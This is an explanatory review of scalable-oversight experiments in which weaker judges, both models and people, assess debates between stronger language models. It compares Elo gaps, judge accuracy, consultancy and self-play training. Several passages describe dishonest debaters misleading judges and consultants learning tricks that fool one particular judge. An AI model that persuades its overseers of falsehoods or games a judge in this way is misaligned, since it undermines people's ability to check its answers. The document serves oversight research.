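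In the table, both debaters have the same correct-side advantage, but Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grows with skill. Suppose the weaker debater has an advantage of 100 points and the stronger one 300. If the gap in skill is the distance between the midpoints of each debater's two ratings, the two advantages affect a match between them only through their average. That average is still 200, so the results for unequal debaters don't change. But accuracy at parity becomes 64% when two copies of the weaker debater meet and 85% when two copies of the stronger one do.

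### Ratings depend on the judge

After the tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two other judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, so any change in the results came from the judge. The table gives the first debater's win rate in four of the matches, with the implied Elo lead in brackets.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
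| Claude 2.1 (16 critiques) v GPT-3.5-Turbo (plain) | 86.5% (323) | 78.7% (227) | 70.5% (151) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 32) v GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 8) | 81.9% (262) | 74.7% (188) | 69.6% (144) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (best of 16) v GPT-3.5-Turbo (plain) | 77.4% (214) | 72.8% (171) | 64.3% (102) |
| GPT-4-Turbo (best of 16) v Claude 2.1 (best of 16) | 53.5% (24) | 56.9% (48) | 54.9% (34) |

GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges, and across the tournament it spread the debaters' ratings further apart than weaker judges did. In the first three matches, the leads were about half as large with GPT-3.5-Turbo judging as with GPT-4-Turbo.

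The last match does not fit the pattern, and changing the judge can also reorder the debaters. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh and eighth with the other two judges. Khan and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4-Turbo had picked that debater's arguments, so they suited its preferences. Human judges also seem to rate debaters differently from the model judges. The model judges' combined ratings put Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, but the two had very similar results when people judged each model's debates.

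An Elo gap therefore reflects how much more persuasive one debater is than another to a particular judge, and the judge's biases affect it. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for longer arguments, the debaters' ratings rose, so the main experiments had strict word limits. A 200-point gap in one experiment is comparable to a 200-point gap in another only if the judges are the same.

Suppose a weaker judge halves every rating difference in the first illustration. Accuracy falls from 76% to 64% when the debaters are equally skilled, and from 91% to 76% when the honest debater is 200 points stronger. It stays at 50% when the honest debater is 200 points weaker. When the honest debater is 400 points weaker, accuracy rises from 24% to 36%, because this judge is less swayed by the dishonest debater's skill. Real weak judges may not lose sensitivity to truth and skill equally. If a judge became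 half as sensitive to the truth but stayed just as sensitive to skill, accuracy with an honest debater 200 points weaker would be 36%, not 50%.

Accuracy of 64% could result from evenly matched debaters and the weaker judge, or from the original judge and two debaters about 325 points apart, with sides assigned at random. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by having the debaters swap sides and measuring accuracy separately for each assignment. If the debaters are evenly matched, accuracy is 64% in both assignments. If they are mismatched, it is about 95% when the stronger debater argues for the correct answer and 33% when the weaker one does.

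Researchers who use several language models to grade other models' answers have a similar problem, and some of them give each judge its own parameter. In Elo terms, the formula becomes:

P(D1 beats D2 before J) = 1 / (1 + 10^(γ_J(E₂ − E₁)/400))

A judge with half another's γ judges as if every rating difference were half as large. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) shows that comparisons can determine the judges' parameters only relative to one another, and can't determine γ at all if all the models being compared are equally good. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses a similar parameter to indicate how reliable each judge is, because a simple average of the judges' probabilities treats noisy judges like consistent ones.

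The method would suit a debate tournament with several judges, although neither paper is about debate. It wouldn't replace an answer key, because γ doesn't measure whether a judge is right. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* states that γ is "not a measure of objective correctness", and a judge who reliably preferred the smoother liar could have a high γ.

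### Measuring the distance to the judge

A judge doesn't debate, so it has no Elo rating. To measure the debater-judge gap, experimenters need a test that both the debater and the judge can take.

With information asymmetry, the same model can take the test with and without the hidden text. For GPT-4-Turbo on QuALITY, the two scores were 44.5 points apart. Khan and colleagues then calculate how much of this gap a protocol closes, a measure called performance gap recovered:

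PGR = (accuracy with the protocol − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy without help)

A PGR of 0 means the protocol didn't help, and a PGR of 1 means it was as good as letting the judge read the story. Debate had a PGR of about 0.6.

When the judge is a less capable model, the obvious test is to have the debater and the judge each solve the problems alone. Elasky and colleagues did this for their logic puzzles and their code problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a debater, solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%, and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%.

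But a judge only has to recognise whether someone else's solution is right, so Elasky and colleagues also compared the models at that. The critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed solution before any speeches, and the judge gave a verdict after seeing only the problem and solution. Each model's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 43%.

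The two tests can give very different gaps. Qwen3.5-35B solved far more of the code problems than its judge, Qwen3-4B, but its macro-F1 was only 0.7 points higher. The larger gpt-oss model also solved more than its judge, but its macro-F1 was slightly lower. A critic contributes to a debate by recognising errors, so the macro-F1 gap seems the better measure of how much help the judge can get. Neither test involves an opponent, so a mismatch between the debaters can't distort the result.

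### Three ways to change a debate

An experimenter can replace the judge, improve both debaters together, or replace only one debater. The next table uses the example in which the advantage of arguing the correct side grows with skill. D is the weaker debater, D⁺ is 200 points stronger, and J′ is a weaker judge who halves every rating difference. Each match lists the honest debater first.

| Change | Match | Debater-debater gap | Debater-judge gap | Judge accuracy |
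| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (D, D, J) | Zero | Starting level | 64% |
| Weaker judge | (D, D, J′) | Zero | Wider for both | 57% |
| Both debaters improve | (D⁺, D⁺, J) | Zero | Wider for both | 85% |
| Only the honest debater improves | (D⁺, D, J) | Opens | Wider for the honest debater | 91% |
| Only the dishonest debater improves | (D, D⁺, J) | Opens | Wider for the dishonest debater | 50% |

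A weaker judge and a better pair of debaters both widen the debater-judge gap, but in this illustration they move accuracy in opposite directions. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing why the gap widened, as well as its size. The 85% depends on the assumption that better debaters have a larger correct-side advantage. If the improvement helped them more with lying than with telling the truth, accuracy would fall.

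Replacing the judge is the cleanest of the three changes, because the new judge can read the old transcripts, as in Khan and colleagues' comparison. This works only if the judge doesn't ask questions during the debate, since a new judge would ask different questions and get different arguments.

When both debaters improve, they have to improve equally. Khan and colleagues gave the two sides the same prompt apart from the assigned answer. The researchers had tried giving the dishonest debater tips on how to deceive, but accuracy went up, usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

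Replacing one debater, as in (D, D⁺, J), changes both gaps at once. The result needs to be compared with (D⁺, D⁺, J), where the dishonest debater is just as far above the judge but faces an equal. In the illustration, accuracy is 85% in (D⁺, D⁺, J) and 50% in (D, D⁺, J), and the difference is due to the weaker honest debater. An experimenter who compared only (D, D, J) with (D, D⁺, J) would see accuracy fall from 64% to 50% and might wrongly conclude that the judge couldn't keep up with a better debater.

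### Agent score difference

Judge accuracy can be high even when nobody is overseeing the AI. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers a hypothetical protocol in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without checking anything.

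They propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after the AI has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge gives to the incorrect answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero.

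In simultaneous self-play, an AI debates a copy of itself, and neither debater sees the other's argument before giving its own. The two runs have the same transcript because the copy always takes whichever side the AI doesn't. Then p⊥ = 1 − p⊤, and ASD is another way of expressing how well the judge did. A judge who assigns the correct answer a probability of 76% has an ASD of 1.15, which is a 200-point advantage in different units. For the weaker judge's 64%, ASD is 0.58. So when the debaters are equally capable, ASD can change with the debater-judge gap, but it doesn't measure the gap's size.

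Unequal debaters have different ASDs. In the first illustration, the debaters are 200 points apart. If the judge's probabilities equal the win rates, the stronger debater wins 91% of the time when honest and 50% when dishonest, so its ASD is 0.60. The weaker debater wins 50% when honest and 9% when dishonest, so its ASD is 1.70. The stronger debater therefore has much less reason to be honest than at parity. But the two ASDs average 1.15, the same as at parity, so researchers can use ASD to detect a debater-debater gap only if they calculate it separately for each debater.

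Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues pair ASD with a measure of capability, the expected agent score:

EAS = q⊤ log p⊤ + q⊥ log p⊥

The weights q⊤ and q⊥ are the probabilities that the AI argues for the correct and the incorrect answer. They can be one half each, or favour whichever side scores better. If two AIs argue before the same judge, with no opponent or the same opponent, the difference in their EAS reflects how much more persuasive one is than the other. EAS can then detect a debater-debater gap, much as Elo does, and unlike Elo it also works for protocols with only one speaker.

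In a small demonstration with 100 school maths problems and GPT-4o-mini as judge, debaters with a higher EAS also had a higher ASD. The paper presents this as support for Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. When identical debaters argue simultaneously, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because both measures are calculated from a single number, p⊤. The paper's weights favour the better-scoring side, so EAS automatically rises with ASD whenever the judge leans towards the correct answer. Cross-play Elo ratings don't have this problem, because they come from matches against other debaters, which are separate from the debates used to measure accuracy.

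## Does debate help a weaker judge when the debaters are equal?

Experiments with two copies of one model as debaters have mostly favoured debate when the debaters had facts that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything but was a weaker model, debate helped some judges and made others worse.

### People gained and most models did not

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They wanted to separate what a judge learns in a debate from what the judge already believed. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that few non-specialists know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. One statement in each pair is true, and the other is false but plausible. Each judge chose a statement, rated its confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate with three short turns per side, and then chose again.

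One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable. The honest debater pointed to the ban of 1973 and to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist, which might sound reasonable to a reader who had never heard of Concorde.

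Before the debate, 41.3% of the 92 people in this condition picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. A separate group of 80 people went through consultancy with the same model. They started at 51.3% and finished at 48.8%. Converting the published percentages into people shows where the difference came from:

| Protocol | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
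| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The consultant talked people out of true beliefs about as often as out of false ones. Adding an equally capable opponent did little to help people who began with the wrong answer, but it helped most of those who began with the right answer keep it. This pattern is better evidence for debate than the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%, because the groups were so small that chance could explain the difference between those scores.

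Even after a debate, more than four in ten people were wrong. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among those who had begun with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Confidence was some guide to which verdicts to trust. Among everyone who read a debate, including those who later discussed it, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

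The model judges read the same debates:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The gains in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and for people were statistically significant, as was the loss for Gemma-3-4B. The other changes, including losses for two other small open models, were not significant.

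Carro and colleagues think the larger models had little to gain because their training data probably contained the facts. To remove this advantage, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic, which lowered accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%, but made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A judge that didn't change its mind may simply have been following the first instruction.

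Carro and colleagues also worried that a model trained to be truthful might drift towards the honest debater's position when assigned the dishonest role, so they required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with its assigned side. If the dishonest debater still argued less forcefully than it could, these results would overstate how well debate works.

The researchers also tried using several judges to make up for each one's weakness. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. Group accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves didn't help further. With model judges, panels of seven did no better than panels of three, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. This isn't very surprising, since copies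 of one model share the same blind spots. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that mixed different models.

### Checking a proposed solution

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge decides whether a proposed solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle is correct. The same model plays proposer and critic, but they argue against each other only when the critic disagrees with the proposer. The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

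*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives each judge's macro-F1, out of 100. For the "solution only" column, the judge saw the proposed solution but no speeches about it.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
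| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

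In the first three rows, debate beats consultancy by 14 to 16 points. Elasky and colleagues also count the first two maths pairs as successes, but the maths results look weaker when compared with the "solution only" column. All three maths judges did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only brought the result back to the solution-only level, and the Qwen3-4B judge did best with the solution alone.

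The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because its consultancy score rose while its debate score hardly changed.

In the first three rows, most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. This matters if the verdicts are used as rewards in training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for faulty reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

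A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts evenly, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. Judges were 8 to 11 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in the first three rows, and 2.5 and 5 points more accurate for the first two maths pairs. The same reader also complained that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and doesn't test adversarial debate.

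This complaint has some merit. The judges that benefited most ended up within about three points of the critic's score, and rebuttals added nothing to the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues first argued that these judges were checking the critic's claims for themselves. When they reviewed code debates that ended in correct verdicts, they found that Qwen3.5-35B had worked through the solution itself 98% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3-4B and 31% for gpt-oss-20B.

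But a review of correct verdicts can't show what happens when the critic is wrong. When it was wrong, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 87.5% to 46.6%. Part of the fall must be due to harder questions, since critics get those wrong. Even so, Elasky and colleagues now think the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. If so, they have shown that a weak judge benefits from a better checker that is free to give its own verdict, which is useful but is weak evidence about a critic that argues for the wrong verdict.

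### A wide gap or a weak judge?

A small 2026 experiment combined hidden information with a difference in model size. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 invent three fictional worlds, each with about a page of history and politics, and write 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the page and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge, which couldn't read the page, was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. In some runs, the judge could ask for a few fact checks from another copy of the 70B model, which had the page and could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

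| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

A few fact checks made both judges worse, sometimes because the fact checker made a mistake. One judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned only the payment, so the correct reply was "not addressed". The checker replied "no", which made a truthful debater look unreliable. This kind of mistake accounted for about 60% of the debates that the 70B judge got right without fact checks and wrong with them.

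About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of another kind, in which it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then concluded that this debater had the better case. The 70B judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, though in only 39 debates.

The experimenter asked whether the 8B judge did badly because it was so far behind the debaters or because it was too weak to judge well. The computing budget ran out before the experimenter could find out. If the gap is the cause, the 8B model should judge better when two 8B models debate, since their false arguments should be easier for it to spot. If the judge is too weak regardless of the gap, using weaker debaters won't help.

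Changing only the judge can't settle this, because a weaker judge is also further from the debaters in capability. The fictional-worlds experiment also had no run in which the judges saw only the question and the two answers. The 70B model may have been better at guessing which invented answer sounded right. If so, some of the difference between 1.9% and 18.6% is unrelated to debate.

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing this. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024) used two-answer versions of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering subjects such as law, chemistry and history. The judges had the same information as the debaters, and both debaters were always the same model. The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned a "blind" judge on the same 500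 questions without the debates. They tested both kinds of judge on 1,000 new questions.

| Judge | No debate | Debaters of the judge's own model | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | 82.85% | – | – |

The GPT-3.5 judge gained almost no accuracy from debates between copies of GPT-3.5, but about four percentage points from debates between copies of GPT-4o, so it judged better when the gap was wider. GPT-4o mini's results show the same pattern, though the difference between its two kinds of debate is small enough to be chance. With GPT-4o debating, accuracy rose from 73% to 79% to 83% as the judge improved. In this experiment, accuracy was lower with a weaker judge but not with a wider gap between judge and debaters. However, better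 debaters also make better arguments for the correct answer, which could hide some harm from the gap.

With GPT-4o as the judge, debate raised accuracy by about three points. The gain wasn't statistically significant, but that isn't evidence of no gain, so a comment under the post goes too far when it suggests that the benefit disappeared. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only about one point more with the same kind of debate, without best-of-four selection. The improvement of "about 6 points" that the post reports for weak judges holds for GPT-4o mini, but for GPT-3.5 it holds only with best-of-four debaters.

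Without fine-tuning, the GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whichever model's debates it read. Fine-tuning failed when the 500 training debates came from debaters of mixed ability, presumably because the judge learned to ignore the debates.

Elasky and colleagues also tested this question by removing the difference in size between debaters and judge. They kept the code debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The smaller judge did about as well as the larger one when it had a critic, but it benefited more from having one, scoring 14.1 points higher in debate than in consultancy, compared with 3.2 points for the larger judge.

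They also tried replacing their weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, but discarded the results because the new judge so often got stuck repeating itself. A judge that can't finish its verdict is too weak to use, whoever is debating.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the small open models were too far behind to assess their arguments. But people were presumably the furthest behind, and they gained from debate. A simpler explanation seems to be that judges need a minimum level of judging ability. An adult who knows nothing about mirror molecules can still follow an argument about them, while a model the size of Gemma-3-4B perhaps can't. This doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after debate, but its loss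 wasn't statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues also propose a minimum, which they think depends on the subject. For example, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy in maths but not in code, even though the debaters were the same.

On the present evidence, the judge's own weakness looks like a larger problem than the gap between debaters and judge. That gap may still matter with more capable systems. None of these experiments trained its debaters to deceive a judge, and Engels and others, studying scaling laws for oversight, found that oversight's success rate falls as the overseen system gets stronger.

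### When the judge lacks the facts

Debate between equal debaters has had its best results on the QuALITY dataset, with the story hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues recount that in the first attempts on this dataset, short debates did not make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues then ran three-round debates with verified quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling for both debaters.

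| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In consultancy, the model judge was right 54% of the time, close to the 50% it would get by always believing the consultant. Human judges were misled by a lone consultant much less often, but debate still cut their error rate from 22% to 12%.

These judges did far better than the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who reached only 57.6%. One reason may be that Khan and colleagues selected their judges. They recruited 30 people, trained and tested them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. Carro and colleagues' participants mostly read a single debate each and had no special training. The verified quotations probably helped too, since readers of the supersonic debate had only the debaters' word for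 basic facts, such as that Concorde had flown.

Kenton and colleagues compared reading questions of this kind with their closed tasks, and also used questions about images. One model again argued both sides, and the judges ranged from much weaker models to the debating model itself.

On the reading questions, their results agreed with Khan and colleagues'. Debate did better than consultancy, which did better than a judge without help. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little advantage over a judge who answered alone. It could also lower accuracy, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. The image questions provide little evidence about weak judges, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge that could process images.

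Kenton and colleagues suggest one reason for the disappointing results. Developers train language models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate transcript may be unfamiliar to them. This would explain why the GPT-3.5 judge benefited from debate only after fine-tuning on debates. If so, weak judges sometimes fail because they lack practice, which could be fixed without a more capable model. But this can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4-Turbo did well on QuALITY without such training.

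### Why the judge can't simply trust the AI

A weak judge can score well without judging anything. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people chatted with a language model before answering difficult questions. They did better than both unaided people and the model alone, which looked like a success for oversight.

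The transcripts suggest a less encouraging explanation. Recchia and colleagues think many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they led to a correct answer and 5.6 when they led to a wrong one, and people did best when they didn't talk to the model. The pattern didn't appear in the same experiment's questions from QuALITY, where people had five minutes with a long story and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

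Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest, scoring 70% alone. The model also scores 70%, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person follows this strategy, answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest, the pair scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. The pair does better than either would alone, even though the person never assesses an argument.

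Now suppose a better model gets 98% right, including everything the person knows. The pair also scores 98%, because the person catches none of the model's errors. The strategy therefore stops working as oversight when the model knows everything the person knows and more.

In a debate with assigned sides, the judge can't simply believe the AI, because two copies of the same model give opposite answers. The judge also can't defer to the more reliable debater, because the two are equally reliable. If one were known to be more capable, the judge could defer to it, but might go wrong whenever it was assigned the wrong answer. A judge can still answer from prior knowledge, so Carro and colleagues recorded the judge's answer both before and after the debate. Any improvement between the two answers has to come from the arguments.

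Equal debaters have this effect only if they must disagree. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic chooses which side to argue, so a judge can do well by copying the critic, and many apparently did. A judge who does this is relying on an AI's opinion, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, with an argument from a language model for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also read the debates scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The debates can't have stopped people from deferring to the model, because everyone could still ask it to pick an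 answer.

In the main experiment, 106 people each worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then checked it online. Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them test its answer. The list gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

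## What happens to the judge when both debaters improve together?

In most of the experiments with equal debaters, the researchers kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. In practice, a company that uses debate will probably use a better model for both debaters whenever it has one, while its human judges improve little. Each upgrade widens the gap between the debaters and the judge and leaves the gap between the debaters at zero.

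This case causes the most confusion, partly because the usual graph plots judge accuracy from self-play against debater Elo ratings from cross-play. Khan and colleagues defined accuracy using self-play, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does the same. In this work, the finding that stronger debaters help the judge applies to matched debaters.

A general gain in skill cancels out in self-play, so the judge benefits only if the model's correct-side advantage grows.

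### Better debaters and better consultants

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing the correct side. When each debater argued against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. Weaker judges made more mistakes, but their accuracy also improved with better debaters.

Quotations seem to explain much of this. The more persuasive debaters used longer quotations that passed the software's check, while weaker debaters more often invented quotations or repeated themselves. Judge accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues had debaters argue without quoting, and rose well above the usual level when debaters quoted without arguing. On this task, better debaters are largely those that find better evidence, and the story usually contains more evidence for the correct answer.

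They also read every debate that a human judge got wrong. The most common cause was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters could therefore still have helped those judges.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selecting the best of many attempts mostly strengthens their arguments for wrong ones.

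Part of the decline is arithmetic. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. If the judge sides with the consultant in 90% of cases, it must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. At a 100% win rate, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other.

### Training both debaters by self-play

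Choosing the best of several arguments is an easier substitute for training a model to win. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes an attempt at such training, using versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge. For each QuALITY question, the debater wrote one argument for each answer, without seeing the opposing argument. Reinforcement learning rewarded the argument the judge preferred and penalised the other, in proportion to the strength of the preference. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge to pick the correct answers, and trained a "blind" judge that saw only the questions and answers.

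| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rise in the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% reflects the judge's own training, because each figure in the middle column averages over all the debaters, weak and strong, and only the judge changes from row to row. The debaters also gained about 100 Elo points during training, but Radhakrishnan found no strong effect when he plotted accuracy against their ratings. He thought this was probably due more to the abilities of the models then available than to debate itself.

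A clearer benefit from training the debaters came in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. They had first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, because the standard version was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time. The debaters' training worked like this:

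1. Two copies of the model debate a question, and one of them writes two alternative speeches whenever its turn comes.
2. The debate continues separately from each alternative until it ends.
3. The judge's confidence in that debater's answer at the end of each branch gives each speech a score.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech.

The scores came from the judge's confidence, without an answer key. After training, the model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 270 Elo points. In self-play on 433 questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the starting version. Accuracy averaged 77% across training stages, and at that level four percentage points correspond to an advantage of about 40 Elo points for the correct side, so most of what the model learned must have helped it about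 equally whether it argued for the correct or the incorrect answer.

Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy neither rose nor fell. It had fallen in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the difference is probably due to the judges. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, whereas their own judge had learned to be more sceptical.

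The debaters and consultants also learned different habits. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the debaters, their win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the trained judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

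Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that debaters helped the judge by exposing each other's mistakes, which is how Irving and colleagues expected debate to work. The judge was equally accurate whether each side had one turn, with no chance to reply, or two. It was also 75% accurate when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, though neither consultant had seen the other's. If the gains in accuracy come from seeing more evidence, they may stop once the debaters have quoted everything relevant.

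Also, the wider debater-judge gap in this experiment was only a gap in information. The debaters had read the story, but their model, Llama 3 8B, is much less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo.

### Beyond QuALITY

Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, wrote in an online comment that they had tested the link between debater skill and judge accuracy only on QuALITY, and that he would like to see someone try to replicate it on other data. Kenton and colleagues used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-four selection. They rated the debaters on 512 cross-play debates, each with a single opening argument per side, and compared each debater's rating with judge accuracy when that debater argued both sides.

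Better debaters led to somewhat higher judge accuracy when the judge couldn't see the source article, and the correct-side advantage seemed to grow slightly. On closed tasks, where the judge saw everything, debaters differed less in rating and judge accuracy, and the correct-side advantage showed no clear trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges with no other source of information depend more on what debaters write. Best-of-four selection raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but didn't significantly raise judge accuracy. The researchers consider this a mildly bad sign for training debaters, because selection is a stand-in for training.

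The debaters' ratings may also be distorted. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they preferred writing by other Gemini models. With only five debaters, one misplaced rating could noticeably change the trend.

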